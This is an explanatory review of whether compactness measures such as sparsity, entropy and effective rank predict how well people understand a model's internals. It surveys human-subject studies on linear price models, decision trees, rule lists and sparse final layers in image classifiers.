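# Do sparsity, entropy and effective rank predict how well people understand a model's internals?

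## What compactness measures count and what it means to understand a model

Interpretability is the study of why trained machine-learning models behave as they do. Mechanistic interpretability, one part of this field, examines what information the numbers inside a model carry and how the model combines them into an answer. A large language model has billions of these numbers, far more than anyone can inspect. Researchers therefore look for compact internals, in which a few parts account for most of the model's behavior, and hope that people can understand those parts.

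Several statistics measure compactness, including the number of active features, the entropy of an attention pattern and the effective rank of a matrix. A computer can calculate them in seconds, whereas a study with human participants needs recruits, money and often the approval of an ethics board. Papers therefore tend to report only the statistic, as a proxy for how well people understand the model, which is harder to measure. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) described this practice early, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. A researcher declares a class of models interpretable, such as sparse linear models, based on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and then presents an algorithm that optimises within the class. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought the intuition was reasonable but too vague to settle whether two sparse models are equally easy to understand.

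### The parts of a network

A neural network computes in layers. For each input, every layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, and each position in that list is a neuron. The weights are the numbers by which the network multiplies one layer's activations to get the next layer's. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with each input. "Sparse" therefore has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean that few weights are nonzero, so the network has few connections, or that few activations are nonzero, in which case the network may have many connections but only a few matter for a given input.

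Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes the design as a running total. Each token has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Blocks called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform each token's list separately. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head scores every token it can draw on, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and adds up information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. If nearly all the weight falls on one token, a reader can at least see where the information came from.

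Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. The features then cannot all lie at right angles to one another, so each neuron takes part in several of them. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can arise even in a network with enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

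### Why a compact model might be a readable one

The simplest argument for compactness is that people can hold only a few items in working memory at once. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) argues that nobody could use an explanation that listed a thousand features, even if every feature had one clear meaning. A model with fewer parts is also easier to check. A researcher can switch off each of twenty connections in turn and watch what changes, but can't do this with a billion.

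Superposition provides a different argument for sparsity. If a model packs many concepts into few neurons, but only a few concepts matter for any given token, then a description that uses few features per token may recover the concepts themselves. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is based on this idea. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few of them. Either argument can fail without the other, because the units in a short list may be meaningless, and clear units are little help if thousands are active at once.

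Doshi-Velez and Kim listed the number of parts in an explanation as one of several factors that might matter, and offered them all as hypotheses for experiments. They called these parts "cognitive chunks". It may also matter what kind of chunks they are, whether they form a hierarchy, and how they combine. A prototype (a whole example shown as typical) holds much more information than a single feature, so a model with five prototypes is not obviously as simple as one with five features. Domain experts may even prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one.

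### Counting entries in a list

Take a list of N numbers x₁, …, x_N. They could be the feature activations on one token, one token's attention weights, or all the weights of a network. The two oldest measures are

L0 = the number of entries that are not zero

L1 = |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x_N|

L0 is what most people mean by sparsity. Its weakness is that it counts a tiny entry as much as a huge one (Hurley and Rickard, 2008, *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*). A little noise on a list of N zeros raises L0 from 0 to N. L0 is nearly useless for attention, because the function that produces attention weights never outputs an exact zero, so L0 equals the number of tokens available. Researchers can count only the entries above some threshold, but then the result depends on the threshold.

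L0 also provides no useful gradient for training, because slightly changing a nonzero entry doesn't change the count. Standard SAEs therefore train with an L1 penalty. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses another design, which keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. L1 also has a flaw, because halving every activation halves L1 even though the same features are active.

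Entropy looks at how evenly the total is spread. Divide the size of each entry by L1 to get its share, pᵢ = |xᵢ| / L1, and compute

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_N ln p_N), with 0 ln 0 taken as 0

normalised entropy = H / ln N

H is zero when one entry holds everything and reaches ln N when all entries are equal, so the normalised version runs from 0 to 1. Raising e to the power H gives a count of how many equal parts would have the same entropy. Del Giudice (2020) notes in *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists, that ecologists have used such counts for decades to state the effective number of species in a community. The choice between the count and the normalised entropy matters for attention because texts vary in length. A head that divides its weight equally between two tokens has a count of 2 whatever the length of the text, but its normalised entropy is 0.5 in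 a text of four tokens and 0.1 in a text of 1,024.

The table shows two short lists on which the measures disagree. The last column gives the Gini index, which economists devised to measure inequality of wealth. With the entries sorted from smallest to largest, the index is 1 − 2 Σ (xₖ / L1) × (N − k + ½) / N. It is zero when all entries are equal, and higher values mean more concentration.

| List | L0 | L1 | Normalised entropy | Entropy-based count | Gini index |
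|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | 4 | 1 | 0.12 | 1.18 | 0.72 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

The second list is more compact by L0, but the first is more compact by entropy and the Gini index. L1 is the same for both. If L0 counts only entries above 0.05, the first list's L0 drops from 4 to 1, making it the more compact of the two. Which ranking is right depends on how the model uses the first list's three faint entries, which the list doesn't show. If they are noise, 1.18 is a fair description. If a later layer multiplies them by a hundred and relies on the result, a reader who skips them will misunderstand the model, and 4 is the better number.

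Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures against six criteria. For example, a sparsity score must fall when part of a large entry is moved to a smaller one, and it must not change when every entry is multiplied by the same constant or when the list is joined to a copy of itself. Only the Gini index meets all six criteria. L0 meets two and L1 meets one. The list (0, 1, 3, 5) is more concentrated than (0, 2, 3, 4), but L0 and L1 score them the same because both lists have three nonzero entries and add up to 9. These criteria are about wealth and signals, though, so a measure could meet all six without showing what a person can follow.

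The measures disagree mostly because they give small shares different weights. The formula (p₁^q + … + p_N^q)^(1/(1−q)) turns a generalised entropy into a count, and a larger q gives small shares less weight. It gives L0 at q = 0 and approaches the entropy-based count as q approaches 1. For the first list it gives 4 at q = 0, 1.18 at q = 1, 1.06 at q = 2, and 1.03 as q goes to infinity. For the second list it gives 2 at every q.

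### Counting directions in a matrix

Counting active neurons misses a feature that a model stores along a direction involving many neurons, so the alternative is to count directions. If the activations for many tokens are arranged in a matrix with one row per token, singular value decomposition finds a set of perpendicular directions and, for each, a singular value σ that measures how far the data extend along it. The ordinary rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and it has the same problem with noise as L0.

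In 2007 Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed applying the entropy-based count to the singular values:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ), where pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

The effective rank was designed in signal processing as a version of the rank that an algorithm could minimise smoothly, which is impossible with the ordinary rank because it is an integer. The effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and equals the ordinary rank only when all the nonzero singular values are the same. Rotating the coordinates doesn't change it, so it doesn't measure whether the directions in use line up with anything a person could name.

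Two relatives use squared singular values:

participation ratio = (Σ σₖ²)² / Σ σₖ⁴

stable rank = Σ σₖ² / σ₁², where σ₁ is the largest singular value

In *Sampling from large matrices*, Rudelson and Vershynin call the stable rank the "numerical rank" and describe it as a stable relaxation of the rank, which it never exceeds.

Depending on the formula, the same matrix uses four directions or not much more than one. A matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 has an ordinary rank of 4. The values' shares of their total are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which give an entropy of about 1.21 and an effective rank of about 3.36. If the values are squared first, they become 16, 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 22. The largest share rises to 0.73, and the same entropy formula gives an effective rank of only about 2.28. The participation ratio is 22² / 274, or about 1.77, and the stable rank is 22 / 16, or about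 1.38.

Both 3.36 and 2.28 would appear as "effective rank" in current papers. Wang and colleagues apply the original definition to the activations of language models and find that the outputs of attention layers use about 60% of the available dimensions, while MLP outputs and the residual stream use about 90%. Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, cite the same definition but compute it from the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squared singular values. During further training of a web-browsing agent, they found that the effective rank of the late layers rose and fell with the agent's success rate in a model with 4 billion parameters, but not in one with 8 billion. Percentages from the two methods should not be compared with each other. Neither team asked whether a low rank made anything easier for people to understand.

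Del Giudice's tutorial treats the three squared-value counts as one family and recommends the entropy-based one for general use, with the participation ratio as a cautious lower bound. It considers the count that depends only on the largest eigenvalue, which is equivalent to the stable rank, too insensitive for most purposes. In an example from personality research, 30 traits measured in 617,180 people overlap so much that they amount to about 17.5 uncorrelated ones. This does not mean that there are 17 or 18 underlying traits. Similarly, data with an effective dimension of 2 need not lie on a flat sheet, since a rounded cloud stretched in one direction can have the same value. The measured value also rises with noise and falls when the sample is small.

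### Four kinds of understanding

People who say they understand a model may mean any of four things, and experiments rarely test more than one or two of them.

People who say they understand a model may mean that they can predict what it will do, which is called simulatability. In the standard test, described by Doshi-Velez and Kim, people see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In a harder version, they say how the input would have to change for the model to give a different answer. The results are easy to score, but a person can do well without knowing anything about the internals. For example, someone who has noticed that a spam filter blocks every message containing the word "invoice" can predict that it will block the next one.

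People who say they understand a component may mean that they recognise what it responds to. To test this, a researcher collects the texts or images on which a neuron or feature is most active and asks people what these have in common. Since an SAE can have over a hundred thousand features, language models now do most of this work. In the usual procedure, as Zhang and Wang describe it, one model, the explainer, reads passages on which the feature was highly active and writes a short description of it. A second model, the judge, uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on new passages. The accuracy of those predictions is called the autointerp score. It measures how useful the description is to a language model, and experiments are needed to find out how closely it agrees with people's judgements.

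The choice of test passages can distort the score. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that responds to mentions of either Socrates or Los Angeles and is active on about one token in ten thousand. A random sample of passages will probably mention neither, in which case the test has no positive cases and cannot show that a description mentioning only Socrates is incomplete.

A third meaning is having a faithful account, one that matches what the model computes. This differs from having a plausible account, which is one that people find convincing. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, requires explanations to be both useful to people and accurate about the model. It warns that accuracy can be very hard to measure, especially for explanations that identify which parts of the input mattered. For internal components, the main check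 is intervention. Researchers ablate a component, setting it to zero or to its average value, and see whether the behaviour changes as the account predicts. Even a successful intervention leaves room for doubt because, as Barez and colleagues warn, a direction that controls a behaviour may be only one of several places where the model represents it. An account can also be perfectly faithful but useless to people, as a printout of every weight would be.

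The fourth kind of understanding is the ability to catch the model's mistakes, which is what someone overseeing a model needs most. The other three do not guarantee it. A person who can predict a model's usual outputs may be slower than others to notice an unusual one, and a neat label on a feature can discourage a closer look.

### Who does the judging

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations into three levels, according to whether people take part and how real their task is.

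- In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task. If a model is supposed to help doctors with a diagnosis, doctors make diagnoses with it. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline: how much explanations written by other humans would have helped.
- In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Lay participants can predict outputs or choose the better of two explanations, which allows larger and cheaper studies.
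- In functionally-grounded evaluation, nobody takes part, and a formal quantity such as sparsity stands in for the quality of the explanation.

The 2021 survey found that researchers working on language rarely evaluated explanations on the real task, because each study takes so long and covers only one application. The survey also uses "functionally-grounded" for tests of faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model. A functionally-grounded evaluation may therefore measure faithfulness rather than sparsity.

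Doshi-Velez and Kim hold that evaluation without human experiments is most appropriate for a class of models or a measure that someone has already validated, for example in experiments with people. Their example is a paper that shows its method is "more sparse" than its rivals, which assumes that an earlier human study found sparsity to be the right goal. They also allow such evaluation when a method is still immature or human experiments would be unethical. But a sparsity figure with no human study behind it doesn't show that people understand the model better.

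### Three tests for a proxy

"Validated on people" is still ambiguous, because we might want three things from a compactness measure, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

The easiest claim to check is that the measure predicts which components within a single model people will understand best. Researchers can compute the measure for a few hundred neurons, have people try to say what each one responds to, and see whether they do better on the compact ones. A positive result helps researchers decide which neurons to examine first, but it doesn't show that compactness makes neurons easier to understand. If neurons in the early layers detect simple patterns and also happen to fire rarely, rare firing would predict readability across the network. But forcing a neuron in a late layer to fire rarely might leave its pattern as hard to understand as before.

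Testing whether training for compactness makes a model more understandable requires a different experiment, with at least two models that differ in how strongly training pushed them towards compactness and in as little else as possible. Accuracy is usually the hardest thing to keep equal. A model that became simpler by losing accuracy may be easier to follow, but it is no longer the model anyone wanted to understand. This experiment can also disagree with the ranking test in the other direction. Training for compactness might make every component clearer even though, within each model, the most compact components are no clearer than the rest.

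A measure may stop tracking understanding once a model has been trained hard to improve it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle from economics that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Training can reduce L1 by shrinking activations that all stay in use. It can reduce entropy by making one entry very large while the small ones still carry information, as in the list that begins with 0.97. It can reduce L0 by loading more onto each remaining feature, and there is some sign of this in practice. Zhang and Wang define a feature's dominance as its share of the total activation on an input. Among SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, sparser SAEs had more dominant features in 17 of the 18 combinations of size and design that they compared. They leave open whether the pressure towards sparsity splits activations into finer units,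 or mostly suppresses the weaker features and concentrates the computation in a few strong ones. L0 would be equally low in both cases, so telling them apart requires a new test of the features themselves after training.

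## Small models that people can work through by hand

Small models allow a clean test of whether compactness helps people, because a person with a calculator can do everything the model does. Examples are a price formula with two terms, a short list of rules, and a decision tree, which is a flow chart of questions that ends in an answer. Researchers can score a participant's guess against the model's output, and they can lengthen the model while changing almost nothing else. Most such studies are what Doshi-Velez and Kim call human-grounded, meaning that lay people do a simplified task.

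### One set of predictions, shown four ways

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested a price formula on 3,800 people in four experiments. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk (a website for small paid tasks) estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for.

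Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its number of bathrooms, its floor area and its distance from the subway. They also had the help of a linear model, which multiplies each fact it uses by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adds up the results. The model used either two of the facts or all eight, and participants either could see its coefficients or could not. The two-feature model was

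price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

so it priced an apartment with one bathroom and 750 square feet at $840,000. The eight-feature model kept these three numbers and added a coefficient for each of the other six facts.

A large model usually takes longer to describe than a small one and also gives different answers, so people may do better with one of them simply because it is the better model. To avoid this problem, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used two models that were almost equally accurate, and for the main comparisons they picked apartments on which the predictions agreed after rounding to the nearest $100,000. Participants in every group therefore saw the same apartments and the same predictions, and only the presentation of the model varied. However, people with the two-feature model knew six things about each apartment that the model ignored, and some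 may have thought it crude for that reason.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve new ones. For each new apartment they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the selling price. A fifth group had no model. The 2021 version of the paper gives these averages for the ten ordinary apartments in the test:

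| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance between their own estimate and the model's | Error in their own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, coefficients visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, coefficients visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, coefficients hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, coefficients hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
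| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

Participants predicted the model's output best when it had two features and they could see the coefficients. When the coefficients were hidden, the number of features mattered much less. Showing eight coefficients seems to have been worse than hiding them, since the group that saw eight made the largest errors of the four. Even in the best group, many people cannot have worked the formula out correctly, because they missed the rounded prediction by more than $50,000, and exact arithmetic gives an answer closer than that.

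Being better able to simulate the model did not help people use it better. The team had expected people's estimates to be closer to the small visible model's predictions than to the large hidden one's, but the average differences were $155,000 and $151,000, which were not significantly different from each other. Following the model more closely would have improved people's estimates for ordinary apartments, where its errors were smaller than theirs. People did report slightly more confidence in the small visible model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

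The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants elsewhere in the United States. People guessed the small visible model's predictions with an average error of $12,000, compared with $20,000 to $26,000 for the other models. As in the first experiment, they followed the small visible model no more closely than the large hidden one, but the difference in stated confidence did not recur.

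### Catching the formula's mistakes

The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the apartment's size. To exploit this flaw, the team ended the test with two unusual apartments. Apartment 11 was real, with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature formula predicts $1.19 million. The team invented apartment 12, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models predicted a price of about $1.5 million for it. Apartment 12 had no selling price, so the team measured how far people's estimates differed from the model's.

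People who could see the model's coefficients stayed closer to the inflated price of apartment 12 than people who couldn't (p = 0.003, so chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference). The researchers had expected that seeing the bathroom coefficient would help people spot the problem. The second experiment gave the same result (p < 0.001). For apartment 11, people with visible coefficients were further from the true price in both experiments, but their distance from the model's prediction was not significantly different from that of the other groups.

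The effect did not appear in the third experiment. This time 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before hearing about any model, then saw the model's predictions and revised their estimates. Visible coefficients made no significant difference on either odd apartment (p = 0.34 for apartment 11 and 0.85 for apartment 12). The experiment also measured how far people followed the model by their weight of advice, which is the fraction of the gap between their first estimate and the model's prediction that they closed when revising. This did not differ significantly between the small visible model and the large hidden one.

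Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offered two explanations for the change. One is information overload, in which the numbers describing the model distract people from the apartment's details, so they fail to notice that the apartment is strange. The other is anchoring, in which people's later estimates shift towards a number they can see. In the first two experiments, people gave their own estimate while looking at their guess of the model's prediction. Those who saw the small visible model were good at guessing its predictions, so for apartment 12 they were probably looking at a high number. In the third experiment, they were looking at their own earlier estimate instead.

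A pilot for the third experiment, which showed participants the model during the task, suggests how easily a simple formula affects people's own judgement. Before seeing the model's prediction, participants with the small visible model gave first estimates that were closer to it than other participants' were. The researchers suspected that these people had learned the coefficients from earlier apartments and were applying them. If so, their estimates were a sign of understanding, in the sense of simulatability, but were no longer an independent check on the model.

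For the fourth experiment, the team recruited 800 people and dropped the step in which participants guessed the model's prediction, which removed that anchor. The experiment included two odd apartments, apartment 12 and an even stranger one with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. On these two only, half of the participants saw a red warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people who could see the coefficients again stayed closer to the inflated prices than people who could not (p < 0.001 for both apartments). With the warning, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.996 for apartment 12 and 0.10 for the other).

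The error-detection result appeared in three of the four experiments, and it disappeared when people formed their own view first or when a message pointed out the oddity. It persisted when the team removed the guessing step, so anchoring on one's own guess cannot be the whole explanation. The evidence for overload is indirect, because the team did not record what participants looked at or how they reasoned. "Overload" is also a strong word for the fourth experiment, which used only the two-feature model, whose formula contains just three numbers. The team had left out the eight-feature model because the number of features had not seemed to strongly affect whether people caught mistakes. If three numbers are enough to distract people from a third bathroom, making the model sparser will not solve the problem.

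Visible coefficients can still help people find a model's faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the odd apartments by reading the coefficients and seeing that the model would overvalue an extra bathroom, which would have been much harder with a black box. Their participants had a different job, which was to price one apartment after another for a flat fee of $2.50. For that job, the researchers suggest asking people for their own estimate first, flagging unusual cases automatically, and hiding the coefficients until someone asks for them. They had not tested these suggestions as interface designs, and they caution that results might differ with other models, domains or users.

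### Counting the steps a person has to carry out

The number of features only roughly indicates how much work it takes to run a model. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) proposed counting the steps instead. They ran each model's prediction as plain Python code and counted every arithmetic and true-or-false operation it performed on a given input.

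In a decision tree, each branch point takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the path has ended, and choosing which way to go. An answer five branches down takes 17 operations, 15 for the branches and two for the end point. An answer ten branches down in the same tree takes 32. The count therefore depends on the input as well as the model, and a huge tree can be quick to run on an input that reaches an answer early.

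Slack and colleagues asked 1,000 people to run three models by hand: a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and a neural network with a few neurons. Participants used worksheets to do the arithmetic for the last two. The researchers had trained the models on made-up data with two, three or five input numbers, so nobody could rely on outside knowledge. After working out a model's yes-or-no answer, participants said what the answer would be if one input changed slightly. They could look at their earlier calculations for this second question but had no blank worksheet. The analysis covers the 930 who passed an addition check and said they had really tried.

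| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Someone guessing at random would get each question right half the time and both right a quarter of the time. On the changed input to the neural network, participants did not do significantly better than guessing.

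People took longer as the number of operations rose, and some simulations of a neural network took more than half an hour. Accuracy clearly fell with more operations for decision trees, but showed no clear trend among the logistic regressions or among the neural networks. The paper's general conclusion, that people become less accurate as operations increase, therefore seems to rest on the trees and on comparisons between types of model. Those comparisons cannot separate the effect of more operations from the effect of a harder type of model, because the neural networks and the logistic regressions had no operation counts in common.

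Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than 100 operations, though only the neural networks in their study were that large. Within the range they tested, the number of operations predicted how long people took, but it predicted accuracy only for decision trees.

### Longer rules cost time

Two models with the same number of operations may still be laid out differently. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which kinds of length make explanations hardest for people to use. They wrote sets of rules about which food or medicine suited a fictional alien, so that participants could not draw on what they already knew. Under one rule, a grumpy alien on a rainy day might want dairy or vegetables.

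Participants used the rules to make a recommendation, to check one, or to decide whether its correctness would change if one observation about the alien changed. The researchers varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10), the length of each line, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often a condition recurred. They recruited 900 people but analysed data from only 367, mainly because many of the others had failed the practice questions.

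Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to reach a correct answer, and each new concept added about six seconds. After correction for multiple tests, the effect of new concepts was significant in both settings (food and medicine), but the effect of extra lines was significant in only one. Repeating a condition did not significantly affect time, and none of the three changes significantly affected accuracy.

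Participants were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a condition in full each time than when the rules defined a named concept once and reused it. For example, the rules could define an alien as "windy" when it is coughing or checking the news, and use that word afterwards. The researchers had expected such names to save time. A named concept makes each line shorter, but readers have to find the definition and then return to the rule. These concepts were also arbitrary and new, and a familiar name might slow readers less. Even so, the result suggests that naming a network's internal parts may not make it easier to read.

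Length may still cause errors, even though accuracy stayed flat. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people probably slowed down on hard questions rather than making mistakes. Accuracy was much lower in pilot studies with time limits. The researchers had also removed more than half of the recruits, which left the people who could already do the task. A busy doctor checking a recommendation against ten rules might well make the errors that these participants avoided by slowing down.

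In an earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), 600 recruits only checked recommendations. They took three to four seconds longer for each extra line and gave longer explanations lower ratings. The effects on accuracy were small and mixed. In the medical setting, people were slightly less accurate with more lines and slightly more accurate with more new concepts. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that complexity sometimes leads to errors and sometimes makes people think more carefully.

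### Different counts choose different trees

A designer who wants a readable model still has to decide which count to minimise. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, compared four ways of measuring the complexity of a decision tree:

- the total number of nodes, which are the points where the tree branches or ends
- the number of features that the tree uses anywhere
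- the average length of the path from the top of the tree to an answer
- the average number of different features along that path

A tree can be low on one of these counts and high on another. For example, a tree that splits on a person's age at four different cut-offs uses only one feature but may have long paths.

Lage and colleagues generated a large collection of decision trees for each of three datasets, all above a set accuracy. They also trained neural networks on a fourth dataset and used small trees to approximate each network's behaviour near particular inputs. A model that ranked best by one of the four counts could rank far down by another. In simulations that treated one count as the "true" measure of readability, estimating it roughly from a few inputs could be better than calculating a different count precisely. The researchers took this as a reason to test people on a few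 examples instead of optimising an arbitrary proxy.

They then tried the search with a group of machine-learning researchers, who worked out the predictions of one tree after another while an algorithm used their response times to choose the next tree. The algorithm looked for trees that people could work through quickly, without access to the four counts. On a mushroom dataset, where the trees predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, the search had settled after ten rounds on a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths. On census data, where the trees predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, it settled on a tree with the fewest features.

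The evidence is thin because it covers only the speed of a small group of specialists. In an earlier pilot on Mechanical Turk, results varied too much from person to person to guide the search. Practice probably explains little of the improvement, because someone who took the same quiz ten times became only about two seconds faster. If the result holds, no single count is right for decision trees in general, because changing the data changed which count matched people's speed, even though the task and type of model stayed the same.

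### Preferring a longer rule

Some people prefer longer models. Lavrac (1999), in *Selected techniques for data mining in medicine*, described a case in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones. Lage, Ross and colleagues cite this case as a sign that the usual counts leave something out. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, found no strong preference for simple rules and a weak preference for longer ones in some domains.

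Fürnkranz and colleagues studied plausibility, which they define roughly as how likely a user is to accept a model as an explanation for a prediction. People may accept a rule for reasons that have little to do with whether they can follow it. Fürnkranz and colleagues relate their results to several known biases, including the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. Extra conditions may make a rule more convincing in the same way, by giving a fuller picture. Someone who finds the rule convincing may be no better at predicting the model's output or noticing when the model is wrong.

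Doctors may also have a good reason to prefer the longer tree if it confirms things they already know, as Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested. But their preference alone doesn't show whether they chose it for that reason or because the detail appealed to them.

People's opinions of a model are sometimes a fair guide to how hard it is to use. In the 2019 alien experiments, participants gave worse ratings to the kinds of explanation that took them longer, although working faster also raised their hourly pay. In the first apartment experiment, however, people reported more confidence in the small visible model but did not follow it more closely. To find out whether people understand a longer rule better, researchers have to ask them to apply it. When Lage, Chen and colleagues did this, people were slower with rules that had more lines, and no more accurate.

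## Image classifiers with a sparse final layer

The last step of a deep image classifier is a formula much like the one for apartment prices, though nobody can work through the whole network by hand. The earlier layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, called deep features. For each class, such as "snorkel", the final layer computes a weighted sum of the features, and the class with the highest total is the model's answer. ResNet-50, a widely used network, has 2,048 deep features. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, so a ResNet-50 trained on it has about two million weights in the final layer alone.

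Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, made the final layer sparse and left the rest of the network unchanged. Their work is the strongest early evidence from human participants that sparsity helps people understand a deep network. It also comes close to the experiment needed to test sparsity as a proxy for understanding, because the sparse and dense versions of the model have the same features and nearly the same accuracy.

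### Refitting one layer

Wong and colleagues froze a trained network, recorded its deep features for the training images, and fitted a new final layer to them. The fitting procedure minimised

prediction error + λ × (0.99 × sum of the weights' sizes + 0.005 × sum of their squares)

This penalty, known as the elastic net, is almost entirely an L1 penalty. L1 pushes small weights toward zero as strongly as large ones, so weights that contribute little to accuracy end up at exactly zero. An L1 penalty on weights would be ineffective if training could shrink the weights and enlarge the features to compensate, but here the features are frozen.

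A larger λ leaves fewer nonzero weights. The researchers fitted the layer at many values of λ and chose the sparsest version whose accuracy on held-out images was within 5% of the best. With this layer, a standard ResNet-50 used about 20 features per class instead of 2,048, and its test accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%.

### Guessing which photograph the model prefers

Wong and colleagues ran their main human test on a different ResNet-50, which they had trained on images altered to fool it. Such networks are less accurate, but pictures of their features are easier to read. This network's sparse final layer used an average of 39 features per class and classified 57.7% of test images correctly.

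Workers on Mechanical Turk saw each feature as a synthetic image, which a program had adjusted until the feature responded strongly. Each task had four steps:

1. The researchers chose a class and drew five features at random from those that the layer used for it, leaving out any with less than 5% of the largest weight.
2. Workers saw the five synthetic images, each with its weight rescaled to between 0 and 100. They did not see the name of the class.
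3. They chose which of three photographs best matched the patterns. The model's probability for the class put one photograph in the top 0.01% of test images, one between the 98th and 99th percentiles, and one between the 90th and 95th.
4. The correct answer was the photograph with the highest probability, whatever it actually showed.

The team ran 1,000 tasks for each type of layer, gave each task to five workers, and took a majority vote weighted by their confidence. Workers chose correctly in 63.0% of tasks with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one, compared with the 33.3% expected from guessing.

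Some workers may have recognised the object in the patterns and looked for a photograph of it. That would help only when the correct answer, the photograph the model ranked highest, belonged to the class. In those tasks, accuracy was 72.2% with the sparse layer and 44.0% with the dense one. When the correct photograph belonged to another class, workers still found it 57.3% of the time with the sparse layer and 30.6% with the dense one, so they were to some extent predicting the model's behaviour.

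### Five features out of 39, or out of 2,048

Five features are about an eighth of those the sparse layer uses for a class, but only one in 400 of those in the dense layer. The 5% cut-off narrows this gap somewhat by removing the dense layer's weakest features. Even so, a worker who understood all five dense features perfectly might have been unable to guess the model's choice, because the features that determined it were not shown. Workers may have done better with the sparse layer because they saw a larger share of its features, even if those features were no easier to understand.

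A fairer test would show people the dense layer's heaviest features, or enough features to cover the same share of the total weight in both layers. Wong and colleagues did not try this with people, but they measured each layer's accuracy with only its heaviest features and with only the others. The table gives some of their results as percentages. The last two rows are for BERT, a language model, sorting sentences into two categories.

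| Task | Heaviest features | Dense: all | Dense: heaviest only | Dense: others only | Sparse: all | Sparse: heaviest only | Sparse: others only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard network | 10 | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
| ImageNet, network trained on altered images | 10 | 61.2 | 29.0 | 34.7 | 60.0 | 45.8 | 19.8 |
| Ten kinds of scene, standard network | 10 | 83.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 10.0 |
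| Positive or negative sentiment | 5 | 91.5 | 53.1 | 91.3 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 50.9 |
| Toxic or non-toxic comments | 5 | 83.3 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 82.5 | 82.3 | 50.0 |

The second row covers the kind of network used in the human test. Its ten heaviest features gave 45.8% accuracy in the sparse layer and 29.0% in the dense one. This calculation involves no human judgment, so coverage probably explains at least part of the workers' advantage with the sparse layer. But 29.0% is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes, so workers who saw the dense layer's heaviest features, instead of a random five, might well have scored above 35.6%.

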